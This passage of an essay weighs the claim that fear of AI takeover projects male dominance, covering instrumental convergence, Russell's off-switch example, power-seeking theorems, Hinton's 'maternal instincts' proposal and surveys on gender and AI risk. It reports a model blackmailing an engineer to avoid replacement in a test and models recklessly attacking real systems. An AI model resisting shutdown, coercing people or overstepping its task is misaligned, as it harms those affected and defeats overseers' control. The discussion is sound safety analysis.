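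Bostrom concluded, as Pinker did not, that if a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, people cannot count on a very intelligent machine to have good ones. He combined this with a second thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals give an agent the same reasons to stay in operation and gain resources, just as a surgeon and a sculptor both need money and good health. Bostrom listed self-preservation, resources, better technology, greater intelligence, and keeping one's present goals as things that would help with almost any aim. Few AI experts recognised the term "instrumental convergence" when researchers surveyed them.

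Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put the point to LeCun and Zador in a Facebook discussion after their article appeared, which is preserved in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on its way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person instead.

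Suppose a delivered coffee is worth 1 point and there is a 1% chance that the person will switch the robot off. The robot's expected score is 0.99 points if it leaves the button alone and 1 point if it presses it. A robot that maximizes its expected score will therefore press the button, however small the chance of being switched off. As Russell said, this requires "no hatred, no desire for power" and no built-in instinct to survive.

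LeCun replied that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a robot without safeguards. If its designers subtracted 5 points for harming someone, pressing the button would be worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the robot would not press it. LeCun compared leaving out such penalties to building cars without brakes. He added that designers could correct the robot's objective when problems appeared, and that a second machine built for the purpose could stop one that went wrong.

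The penalty works only for the harms it covers. A robot that locks the door so that nobody can reach the switch hurts no one, so it again scores a full point. Zador had suggested a force field around the off switch as a harmless alternative to killing. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid. He also pointed out that Facebook had designed its platform to maximise clicks and later had to change the objective. LeCun thought this showed that people fix their mistakes, but to Russell it was an example of clever companies giving powerful systems the wrong objective.

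Zador also made a projection claim that takes account of instrumental convergence. He granted that killing could be a solution to the robot's problem but thought it an unnatural one, like solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638. He said people notice it because killing is one of the main solutions that humans default to. This is a fair warning about how people choose their examples, but it doesn't affect the robot's reason for staying switched on, which applies equally whether its methods are peaceful or violent.

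Yoshua Bengio, who moderated the discussion, thought the two sides mainly disagreed about whether people could reliably give machines the right values, and how sure they needed to be. Neither question depends on a claim about men. Bengio suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9% chance of success and Russell would not. With more than eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction amounts to more than eight million deaths on average.

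Pinker's 2019 chapter discusses this second kind of danger, in which a machine does harm while pursuing a goal people gave it. He calls such scenarios "self-refuting" because they imagine a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people meant. He does not accuse anyone of projection here. Today's language models often understand what people mean from context, which gives his objection some support. But his own principle that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" implies that a machine could understand people's wishes without sharing them, as a swindler does with a victim's.

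Chiang's version is harder to answer this way, because he was criticising the assumption that a machine would stop at nothing to reach its goal. Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He compared Chiang to someone who notices that fusion power plants would resemble stars, decides that stars are the real fusion plants, and concludes that nobody will ever build one. A resemblance between ruthless companies and imagined machines doesn't make the machines impossible. Russell used the same resemblance to argue that the danger was real. He told LeCun that oil companies had pursued the fixed objective of profit and outwitted the rest of humanity over climate change, although nobody had designed them to threaten anyone.

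A feminist could develop Chiang's idea by questioning the model of an agent behind these examples. The coffee robot acts alone, pursues only its score and treats the person as an obstacle. It resembles "economic man", the self-interested calculator of economics textbooks. Feminist economists have long criticised him as a portrait of a man who has somebody else at home to cook his dinner, and Kielos-Marçal wrote a book about him before she wrote about Musk. If theorists find such agents natural because of their own lives, they may overestimate how many real systems will behave like one. But companies train many AI systems by rewarding success at tasks, and experiments on those systems can show how closely they resemble the coffee robot.

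### Counting preferences

The argument that an agent would prefer to stay on doesn't depend on its goal being points or coffee. Suppose an agent can accept shutdown, or it can stay on and tidy a laboratory, write poems or count stars. If its preferences are random, all 24 (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) rankings of these four outcomes are equally likely. Shutdown comes first in 6 of them, so in the other 18, or three-quarters, the agent's first choice involves staying on.

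With 99 outcomes that require staying on and one that doesn't, the figure rises to 99%. The agent has no special preference for existing, and none of its possible aims involves giving orders. Staying on usually serves its aim because shutdown rules out every other option. Mathematicians have proved more general results of this kind, which philosophers call power-seeking theorems.

The obvious objection is that nobody builds an agent by choosing its preferences at random. If you chose an animal's desires at random, it would almost never want to fetch a stick, but breeders have produced plenty of dogs that do. AI companies also select for the behaviour they want, including stopping when someone asks. The arithmetic applies only to the preferences that training leaves undetermined. If training made 95 of 100 systems accept shutdown and left five with random preferences, about four would prefer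 to stay on (5 × 0.75 = 3.75), compared with 75 if all 100 had random preferences.

The fraction also depends on how one counts. Counting tidying, poetry and astronomy as a single outcome, "carrying on working", leaves two outcomes instead of four, and the agent would then prefer staying on only half the time. The arithmetic doesn't determine which description is right. An agent that prefers to stay on may also be unable or unwilling to act on that preference, let alone disempower humanity. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad raises five challenges to the leading theorems.

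These objections weaken the case for expecting a takeover, but they don't support the projection claim. *Review of debate on instrumental convergence between LeCun* found confusion on both sides of the Facebook debate, though it agreed with Russell and Bengio more often. Someone can share that view, or think the theorems prove very little, without supposing that the people who rely on them secretly want to rule, since a false premise is usually just a mistake.

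### What current models do

When Pinker and LeCun wrote, researchers had almost no systems to test these ideas on. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Companies now sell agents that work for hours without supervision, and researchers have observed some of them deceiving people or getting around restrictions. In a 2025 safety test set in a fictional company, a model that was about to be replaced tried to blackmail an engineer over an affair it had discovered in his email. Egan reports that Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, was not surprised and expected more such cases. In *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, Buntz (2026) reports that Hinton called recent developments "scary".

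Behaviour outside a staged test is more informative. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

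The company was judging its own products. The models had been instructed to attack something, so the incidents were not a rebellion. The failure still looks more like Russell's robot than Pinker's alpha male, because the models kept working on the task and gave too little weight to the people it might affect. The assessment did not report that they wanted authority over anyone. The harm happened during testing, which also counts against Pinker's assurance that engineers test a machine before giving it real power.

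Current models usually do what people ask and stop when told to. This supports LeCun's view that training can shape a system's goals. It is weaker evidence about much more capable systems, which would have more ways to resist and might be better at recognizing tests.

### Whether machines could learn dominance from human writing

Pinker's third step, that AI didn't evolve and so lacks the drive to dominate, was more convincing before language models. These systems learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people, including many descriptions of how men behave. A model could learn to bully and compete for rank from that text without having testosterone, the same way it learns to write sonnets.

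The critics' point can also support fears about AI. If men's domination runs through the culture, as gender scholars say, it also runs through the training data and could become one reason AI is dangerous. In *AI in Mommy Mode* (2026), the independent feminist scholar Streachailt addresses an argument of this kind to Hinton and others who worry about AI. She writes that machines have only our cultural history to learn from, and that this history is "domineering, extractive, and punitive". She thinks AI lacks the material it would need to learn care because that history left out much of what women knew and did.

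The argument depends on where dominance comes from, and its proponents disagree about that. Pinker attributes the drive to biological circuits that machines don't have. Kielos-Marçal blames patriarchy, which people learn. If she is right, a machine that learns from the same culture could learn it too, so fear of a domineering machine would be more reasonable than she allows.

There is some evidence that what people write about AI affects how AI behaves. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites *Alignment pretraining*, a paper from the same year whose full title calls this "self-fulfilling (mis)alignment". If so, both stories about murderous robots and earnest warnings about takeover could help produce badly behaved AI. A critic might then fairly ask safety researchers to be careful about what they publish. That would be a criticism of the warnings' effects, which would make the danger more real.

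It's unclear how large this effect is for dominance, or whether gender has much to do with it. The training data also contains nursing manuals, love letters and advice on sharing toys, and companies do a lot of further training to make models polite. To isolate the effect, researchers could train otherwise identical models on two collections of text, one with most of the bullying and conquest removed, and compare how the models treat people and other machines. To test whether gender matters, they could separately vary the gender of the bullies in the text.

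Such experiments could also help to distinguish imitation from instrumental reasoning. A model that had learned to seek dominance by imitation would sometimes seek rank even where rank was useless, for instance by belittling another program that was helping it, while a model that sought control only as a means would do so when it helped with the task and not otherwise. The blackmail test can't distinguish the two, because blackmail would have helped the model avoid replacement and is also what a character in a thriller would do.

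### Hinton's "maternal instincts"

In August 2025 Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that technology companies were trying to stay "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems and that this would fail once the systems were much smarter than people. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*.

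Hinton's worry was based on instrumental convergence. According to CNN, he told the audience that any intelligent AI agent would quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother, who responds to its cries because of maternal instincts and social pressure. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such instincts into a machine, but said that a machine without them would replace us.

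He also argued that the arrangement would last, since most AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, "because they don't want us to die". This applies Bostrom's point that agents tend to keep their present goals. A mother who could take a pill to stop loving her child would refuse it, because she can foresee what would happen to the child. This tendency makes a badly designed machine hard to correct, but it would also keep a well-designed one kind.

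Hinton has since developed the proposal. The University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?* describes his hope that a maternal AI would also protect people against systems that don't care about them. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes his statement that "we have to make it care about us more than it cares about itself", and tries to make this precise by setting a boundary that the machine must never find worth crossing.

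Unlike the penalty in the coffee example, a boundary that puts care strictly first can't be outweighed by any reward. If a robot only loses 5 points for harming a person, it will refuse to do so for a reward of 1 point but agree for a reward of 50. But almost everything carries some risk to someone, including driving to the shops for milk. A machine that would never accept any risk to people in exchange for anything else might do nothing, so its designers would still have to decide which risks count.

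The proposal makes Hinton an awkward example for the projection claim. He fears a takeover as much as almost anyone, yet he says domination is the wrong response to it. In the same CNN interview, he argued against human immortality by asking whether anyone wanted "the world run by 200-year-old white men". A critic could reply that he still thinks in terms of who controls whom and has only moved humans from the role of master to that of baby. But he expects machines to seek control because control is useful, and his feelings about hierarchy don't determine whether he is right.

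Other AI researchers were unconvinced. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and longtime friend of Hinton's, called it "the wrong way to frame it" at the same conference. Speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor", she said that nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool was powerful, and asked for AI that preserved human agency. Shear preferred to work on collaborative relationships between people and machines.

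Li's objection is about what life would be like if the plan succeeded, since babies make few decisions. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's similar worry that powerful AI systems might care for people in a distorted way, spoiling them until they could do little for themselves. It adds that care is morally neutral, because members of a drug cartel also care about their operation. A caring machine would need to care about the right things, so Hinton's proposal doesn't solve the problem of giving AI good values.

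The published feminist replies have come mainly from journalists and independent writers. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the metaphor sexist, though not necessarily in intent, because it assumes that care is feminine and that self-sacrifice comes naturally to women. She writes that when a patriarchal society builds something dangerous, its imagined solution is "to bolt a woman onto it". She would rather have governance and accountability. She sees the underlying problem as AI's control by a small, privileged group in a few companies, rather than as men against women. In her view, replacing half of the men with women would still produce systems that served the people who pay for them.

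In *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, Harrison Dupré asks whether a maternal instinct exists. Pregnancy and parenthood change the brain, but many mothers feel no immediate bond with their babies, and research suggests that attachment often develops over time. She quotes the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of an automatic, selfless instinct over decades and called it science.

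Streachailt is more sympathetic and calls the proposal "almost correct". She thinks mothers' care comes both from hormones and from what women teach their daughters, and that it works best when a whole family helps raise a child. She concludes that a caring machine would need a caring society around it, or the two would come into conflict like a teenage boy and his mother. She wants AI companies to consult scholars of matriarchal societies. Her claim that these societies show how to design AI is speculative, and anthropologists disagree about whether any society has been fully matriarchal. But she accepts that the danger is real and proposes a feminist response to it, so feminists need not accept the projection claim.

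### Female lines and mothers

Gender essentialism is the belief that women and men have fixed natures that explain how they behave. Most gender scholars, including Connell and Messerschmidt, reject it. Pinker's remark about "female lines" and Hinton's mother analogy can both be criticized as essentialist.

Pinker describes women in general as having no desire to dominate. Men commit about nine in ten of the world's murders, so the sexes do differ on average, but many women are ambitious and many men are gentle. Cohn found both women and men enjoying the language of nuclear war. And if goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker insists, there is no reason to expect an AI system to develop along female lines either, because that would attribute another part of human psychology to a machine.

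The charge against Hinton is similar. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, understood him as wanting to give AI "the qualities of traditional femininity". The selfless mother is an old stereotype of women. In the LessWrong post *Should we align AI with maternal instinct?*, a mother of two said that this picture didn't match her life. On some days she has plenty of love for her children but no patience, and on some nights the instinct "simply evaporates". She has also known mothers who disguise domination as care. One reader imagined another world in which leading Confucian scholars debate how to give AI filial piety, the respect that children owe their parents.

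Replacing the woman in each argument tests whether it depends on the stereotype. Pinker's point still holds if "female lines" becomes "orangutan lines", since he needs only an example of intelligence without a wish to rule. Most of Hinton's argument also holds, because fathers, nurses and foster parents look after people weaker and less capable than themselves too. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik had already proposed a similar model without the stereotype. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she presents parents, grandparents, babysitters and preschool teachers as the people to learn from.

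The word "instinct" is harder to replace, because it suggests something simple and inborn that an engineer could install. Boran cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal feelings depend on chemistry and physiology that computers lack. On his view, a machine could only simulate those feelings, with no guarantee of how it would behave when its incentives changed. But a machine may not need human feelings to treat people well. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* compares the problem to image recognition, where systems don't classify pictures exactly as people do but can still be reliable enough to use. It also warns that relying on strange motives to keep a smarter machine from seizing power would be extremely dangerous.

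Critics of the idea of maternal instinct argue that parents learn to care through months of feeding and comforting a child, and relatives, neighbours and the law step in when parents fail. If the critics are right, a designer following Hinton's comparison of AI to a mother would spend less time looking for an instinct to copy and more on long training, outside checks, and ways to remove people from the control of an AI that treats them badly. Removing them would be the hardest of these to arrange if the AI were much cleverer than everyone else.

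## What surveys show about gender, dominance attitudes and fear of AI

Research on older hazards suggests that men who value dominance should fear AI less than other people do, because men usually worry less than women about new technologies, and the men most comfortable with hierarchy worry least. But if men who value dominance project it onto machines, they should fear AI more than other people do, which surveys can check.

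### The white male effect

A group studying environmental health risks in the United States found this pattern in the early 1990s when they "just happened to run the data by race and gender", as one of them told Science News' *Risky Business*. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994) reported the answers of 1,275 white and 214 nonwhite people. White women rated the risks much higher than white men did, but nonwhite women and men gave similar ratings. White men differed from everyone else, and the finding became known as the white male effect.

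*Gender, race, and perceived risk* (Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) traces the original finding, that white men see less risk than other people, mainly to the 30% of white men who rated risks extremely low. Their ratings pulled down the average for white men as a group, although most white men were not unusually calm about risk. According to Science News, the calm minority also trusted experts more and disliked the idea of the public helping to decide about risks. A second national survey again found that white men differed from other groups, but Finucane and colleagues thought the pattern was more complex than the first survey had suggested.

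Several explanations are possible. Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2007), in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition*, reject three of them:

- Women and minorities might know less about the science, but the differences remain among people with the same education, and they exist even among scientists who specialise in assessing risk.
- Women might worry more because they look after others, but this can't explain why Black men's ratings resemble women's.
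- People with less power and less trust in government might feel more vulnerable. This has some effect, but gender and race still matter after researchers account for it.

Researchers surveyed 1,800 people and measured how far each person favoured hierarchy over equality and individual freedom over collective responsibility. Gender and race affected how people judged risks only in combination with these attitudes. The men who dismissed risks were white men who favoured both hierarchy and individualism. The researchers' explanation is "identity-protective cognition", the tendency to accept or dismiss a danger depending on what it implies for one's own group.

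Such men make up less than a sixth of the American population, according to the Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind the study. Many of them gain status from positions of authority in business and industry. Admitting that industry is dangerous would invite regulation of the work they are respected for.

AI companies are businesses, and white men who favour hierarchy and individualism run many of them. The theory therefore predicts that white men with these views will dismiss warnings about AI, as Andreessen does. The many white men in AI safety who think AI could kill everyone are an exception to the usual pattern.

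However, according to the theory, these men also worry about anything that threatens their own position. The group's blog gives the example of high taxes on business, and adds that men seem more tolerant of risk than women only if researchers leave out the things that frighten such men (Cultural Cognition Project, 2012). Crawford and Cave suggested that a machine cleverer than any human would threaten, in particular, men who owe their rank to their intelligence. Identity-protective cognition is consistent with both this suggestion and Andreessen's views, so a researcher can make a definite prediction only by deciding beforehand whether a particular man has more to lose from AI or from its regulation.

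### Worry about AI in general

Women are warier of AI than men in most surveys. Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues investigated why in a study published in *PNAS Nexus* in January 2026. They surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*). According to Caltech, the data were collected in November 2023 from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteer to take surveys.

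Respondents rated on a ten-point scale whether the risks of generative AI outweigh its benefits. ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* gives the averages as 4.87 for women and 4.38 for men, which makes the women's average about 11% higher. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes this gap as women being "about 11% more likely" to think the risks greater, but the figure compares average ratings, not the shares of women and men who held that view. Both averages are close to the middle of the scale, so the typical respondent of either gender was not especially alarmed.

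The researchers also offered a hypothetical choice between a guaranteed $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so choosing the guaranteed money shows a dislike of uncertainty. More women than men chose it. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that these cautious women saw more risk in AI than cautious men did, while women and men who preferred the gamble gave it similar ratings. The larger share of cautious people among women therefore can't by itself explain the gap in attitudes to AI.

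In an experiment within the survey, respondents read about a company adopting generative AI, and the researchers varied the chance that this would create more jobs than it destroyed. When a net gain in jobs was certain, women and men supported the adoption almost equally. When the chance was 30%, women's support fell to 2.63 on a five-point scale and men's to 2.98. Women also became more supportive of government regulation as that chance fell, while men's views hardly changed.

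Because the researchers chose the odds at random, the experiment is good evidence that uncertainty widens the gap. It doesn't show why women and men respond differently, since nobody can assign gender at random. Magistro attributes part of the difference to upbringing and to women's exclusion from technical fields. Differences in the jobs they hold may also contribute, as women do more of the clerical work that AI could replace. But Fortune (2026) reports that women saw more risk than men whether AI was likely to help with their jobs or automate those jobs.

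*Support for AI Development* (2024) also links attitudes to AI with willingness to take risks. Respondents rated their willingness from 0 to 10, and each extra point went with about 0.2 points more support for developing AI further. If masculinity means being more willing to take risks, this suggests it should make people less afraid of AI.

These results are compatible with the white male effect but don't test it, because the published comparisons are between women and men. A proper test would separate white men from other men, and those who favour hierarchy from those who don't.

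A British study shows that worry also has different consequences for women and men. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026) used two government surveys from 2023 and 2024, with 9,172 respondents in total, and found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was especially wide among people concerned about AI's effects on mental health or the environment. It exceeded 45 percentage points among younger people who were good with computers and very concerned about society, though this subgroup is small.

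Women who worry about AI are more likely to avoid using it than men with the same worry, who often use it anyway. Stephany and Duszynski argue that women's reluctance may be a reasonable response to real harms, and that men's lower concern shouldn't be the standard for judging women's. Their data can't show that worry caused the reluctance, because people who rarely use a tool may also be more willing to believe bad things about it. Still, if women who worry about AI tend to avoid it, fewer of them will end up in a field that involves working with AI systems every day, which could help explain why AI safety has so few women even though women worry more.

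Women are also more supportive than men of regulating AI. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults in April 2023, weeks after an open letter had called for a pause on some AI research. After weighting the answers to match the population, it found that 51% supported such a pause and 25% opposed it. Men were about one and a half times as likely as women to oppose a pause, and women were more in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI.

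Women in the poll were more willing than men to support the measures proposed in warnings about AI. This is some evidence against the idea, which some people in the field have suspected, that the warnings put women off because the people giving them are mostly men. An experiment that attributed the same warning to a woman in one version and to a man in another would be a better test.

### Belief in takeover and extinction

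Rethink Priorities found that everyday worry about AI was more closely related to expecting AI to cause harm in general than to expecting extinction. Someone may worry every day about losing a job to a chatbot and find the idea of extinction ridiculous, while someone else may put the chance of extinction at 5% and rarely think about it. The surveys of general worry are therefore weak evidence about the fear of extinction that critics have in mind.

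Surveys give far fewer separate figures for women and men on extinction itself. Rethink Priorities estimates that 9% of American adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% thought so within 50 years. The demographic difference it highlights on these questions is that older people thought extinction less likely.

In the Rethink Priorities survey, women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but they were also more in favour of a pause. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, only 4% of respondents chose AI, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Republicans chose AI more often than Democrats did (6% against 3%) and climate change much less often. Rethink Priorities reports that men's answers differed from women's in a similar way.

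Survey responses suggest that men may be slightly more likely than women to see AI as the main threat to humanity's survival, but a question that allows only one answer is a poor measure of fear. Suppose a woman and a man both think there is a 3% chance that AI will cause extinction, but she puts the chance for climate change at 5% and he puts it at 1%. She will choose climate change and he may choose AI, though they fear AI equally.

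In the answers about intelligence, men were more inclined to believe that AI would become extremely capable, which the case for a takeover depends on. A man could therefore fear a takeover because he is impressed by the technology, the same reason another man invests in it. A difference between the sexes that arose this way would reflect confidence about AI, which may well have cultural causes but need not involve any wish to dominate.

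*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a survey of 1,151 adults, separated several kinds of fear and comes closest to measuring takeover fears by gender. One of its scales covers "cybernetic revolt", meaning machines turning against people.

| Kind of anxiety | Women's average | Men's average | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a machine revolt | 3.10 | 2.95 | .040 |
| Technoparanoia | 3.49 | 3.27 | < .001 |
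| Losing work to AI | 2.83 | 2.95 | .039 |
| Interacting with AI | 2.70 | 2.91 | .003 |

Women were slightly more afraid of a revolt, and men were slightly more anxious about losing work and about dealing with AI. If a typical man's psychology made him expect machines to rebel, men should have been more afraid of a revolt. But the difference in fear of a revolt is tiny. Given how widely the answers varied, a randomly chosen woman would be more afraid than a randomly chosen man only about 53% of the time. The study also compared women and men on nine scales, so a difference with a p-value of .040 could easily come from chance. The safest reading is that women and men fear a revolt about equally.

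Most people hold neither extreme view. In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, an American study whose title uses the slang term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, most participants disagreed that AI would take over the world. People who were more agreeable, less anxious by temperament and less lonely had more favourable views of AI's effect on society. The results for anxiety and loneliness suggest a simpler explanation than projection, which is that people who are content with their lives also expect better things from technology. Defenders of the projection claim might still cite the result for agreeableness, because disagreeable people tend to be more competitive.

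### Surveys of experts

Gender differences appear larger among AI experts than among the public. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 1,000 AI experts in the United States, conducted in 2024 and published in 2025, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Ignorance of the technology can't explain the women's answers, since they knew it well. But the question was about AI's overall effect, so women who answered negatively may have been thinking of biased hiring software rather than extinction.

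The largest surveys of AI researchers could show whether the gender gap extends to extinction risk. Field (2025) reports in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that AI Impacts has surveyed thousands of researchers who published at leading machine learning conferences, and that roughly 40% of them saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. University College London has surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. Even in a mostly male field, samples this large would include hundreds of women, enough to compare the sexes on each risk separately.

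Field's own survey was much smaller but asked more about reasons. It went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major conference, and 111 responded. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought the risks were overstated. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such terms.

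Field suggests that unfamiliarity with the concepts lowers concern, and recommends explaining them better. Concern could also affect familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger and learn the terms than people who think the subject is silly.

The experts' opinions fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw future AI as an agent that people may not be able to control. About ten of the respondents worked on AI safety. On a five-point scale, they agreed only a little more than academics did that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control (3.71 against 3.35). They agreed much less than academics did that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI (1.29 against 2.93).

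Safety researchers in this small group differed from their colleagues more on whether anyone could stop the machines than on what goals the machines would have. The question about goals is ambiguous because it doesn't distinguish seeking control for its own sake from seeking it to finish a task. Ten people are far too few for firm conclusions, and many of them had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge. But the answers resemble what Koçak and colleagues found in podcast interviews, where the two sides disagreed mostly about what machines can do and whether people can control them.

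### Attitudes to hierarchy and authority

The projection claim is about the desire to rule others, and gender is a rough proxy for that desire because many men don't have it. Psychologists have measured some of the relevant attitudes directly and compared them with people's views of AI.

Conservatism is the broadest of these attitudes. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that more conservative people saw more risk in driverless cars and in using AI for medical diagnosis. The link with perceived risk from AI in general was weaker and may have been due to chance. Men saw less risk than women in all three cases. Conservatives tend to be more comfortable with hierarchy, so the finding about cars and medicine goes against the simple prediction from the white male effect, which is that they would see less risk. But the men that theory describes are also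 individualists, and many conservatives are not.

Authoritarianism combines obedience to authority with attachment to tradition and social order. Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues (2022), in *AI Takeover… doesn’t sound that bad!*, studied it in an online sample of 1,027 Germans. Authoritarian respondents had mixed feelings about technology. They were slightly more positive than others about AI in self-driving vehicles and much more positive about AI in surveillance, but their overall view of AI in robots was no different.

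Authoritarians liked AI best where it would help the authorities keep order. Someone who wants a strong hierarchy may see AI as a way to get one, and has no particular reason to fear it. But the projection claim is about wanting to be a leader, and authoritarianism is mostly about deferring to leaders, so social dominance orientation, or support for hierarchy between groups, is the closer measure.

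*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 472 Serbian adults, 72% of them women, that included both measures. The survey asked whether ChatGPT was a useful assistant, a good learning tool, a threat to people's ability to think, and a danger to humanity, which is close to the belief at issue.

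Social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, did not predict seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity among either women or men. Authoritarianism predicted it weakly among women and not clearly among men. If anything, people with a stronger dominance orientation had more positive attitudes to AI. This link was about the same size in both sexes but statistically significant only among women. Men who scored high on dominance orientation worried more that ChatGPT would weaken people's minds, while women who scored high worried slightly less. Two smaller samples, one German and one Serbian, also showed no direct link between dominance orientation and seeing ChatGPT as a danger to humanity.

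This is the most direct test so far, and it gives the projection claim no support, but it was a weak test. The dominance scale had only three statements, and people's answers to them were not very consistent: its reliability was .36, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least .7. The scale for danger to humanity scored .68. Unreliable measures make correlations look weaker than they are, so a true correlation of .20 would appear as only about .20 × √(.36 × .68) ≈ .10 on these two scales. With about 130 men in the sample, a correlation would need to reach roughly .17 to be statistically significant, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest link. They also adjusted their model after seeing the data, and they describe the results as exploratory.

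Fear of AI can make hierarchy more appealing, so even a clear correlation between this fear and a wish to dominate would not show that the wish causes the fear. *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* (Dolan, 2026) describes three experiments in China. In the first, 270 people read either an article about robots taking over human jobs or one that dismissed robots as a fad. Those who read about robots taking jobs felt less in control of their lives, and this feeling was associated with a stronger preference for clear rankings between people.

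The second experiment, with 400 people, tested whether the loss of control explained the effect. The threatening article did not raise the preference for hierarchy among participants who wrote about a time they had felt in control. In the third, 458 people watched videos of robots performing tasks skilfully or struggling with them. Watching skilful robots made people favour hierarchy only if they had also read that society was disorderly and unprepared for AI.

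The psychologists suggest that people who feel powerless look for order elsewhere. If so, fear of AI could lead people to favour hierarchy, and a critic who saw the two together in a survey could wrongly conclude that favouring hierarchy caused the fear. All the participants were Chinese, and the experiments concerned robots and workplace rankings rather than extinction, so the same effect may not occur among American programmers.

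None of these studies used a questionnaire on beliefs about manhood, such as how far a man should be tough, self-reliant or in charge. Such a questionnaire would test the claims about masculinity even more directly.

### Why averages say little about a small field

None of these studies measured dominance attitudes among AI safety researchers either. The public's answers can't substitute for theirs, because people who work on AI safety are a small, self-selected group.

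Suppose that in some country 30,000 women and 20,000 men are extremely worried about AI. If 0.5% of those women and 4% of those men go into AI safety, the field will have 150 women and 800 men. More women than men are extremely worried, yet the field will be 84% male, the same share that AE Studio found among alignment researchers. The rate at which worried people enter the field matters most in this example, and it depends on who studied computer science, who reads the forums, who has friends in the field and who feels welcome there.

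Critics therefore can't infer from a mostly male field that men are especially afraid of AI. But the finding that women worry more isn't enough to refute the critics, because the projection claim could be false of men in general and still be true of the few hundred who built careers on the danger. Similarly, women in many countries are more religious than men, but that does little to explain why some men become monks.

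A survey of only AI safety researchers could also mislead, because the way people enter the field can make unrelated traits look related. For example, suppose half of 1,000 students fear AI and half crave status, with no connection between the two, so 250 students have both traits and 250 have neither. If everyone with at least one trait joins AI safety, half of the 500 members who fear AI will crave status, compared with all of the 250 who don't. Within the field, people who fear AI will therefore appear less interested in status than their colleagues. This kind of selection can also hide a real connection or reverse it.

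### A study that would test the claim

A better study would compare AI safety researchers with people who have similar training but different opinions: AI ethics researchers, machine learning researchers who work on neither subject, and engineers who want AI to develop faster. It would need enough women in each group to test whether any pattern is specific to men. Researchers need about 200 people to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of .20, and nearly 800 for a correlation of .10. They could probably recruit 200 people from AI safety alone but would struggle to recruit 800.

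Participants would complete a full-length dominance questionnaire, a measure of attitudes to manhood, and questions about how much their standing depends on being clever. Highly educated people know that it looks bad to favour hierarchy, so many would give the lowest possible scores. The study could reduce this problem by adding colleagues' descriptions of the participants, or tasks in which people choose between a larger reward and a higher rank.

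Participants would also estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe and describe how they expect it to happen. One option would be a machine that wants to rule people. Others would be a machine that takes control as a means to another goal, a group of humans who use AI to seize power, and an accident. The rival explanations predict different answers:

- If the projection claim is right, people who score high on dominance should be the most likely to expect a machine that wants to rule, whatever they think about the speed of AI progress.
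- If men fear losing their rank, as Crawford and Cave suggested, fear should be greatest among those whose standing depends most on their intelligence, and it need not involve a machine with any desire for power.
- If the white male effect applies to AI, white men who favour both hierarchy and individualism should be the least worried, and AI safety should contain few of them.
- If the dispute is mainly about technology, expectations about progress and control should predict people's fears, and the personality measures should add little.

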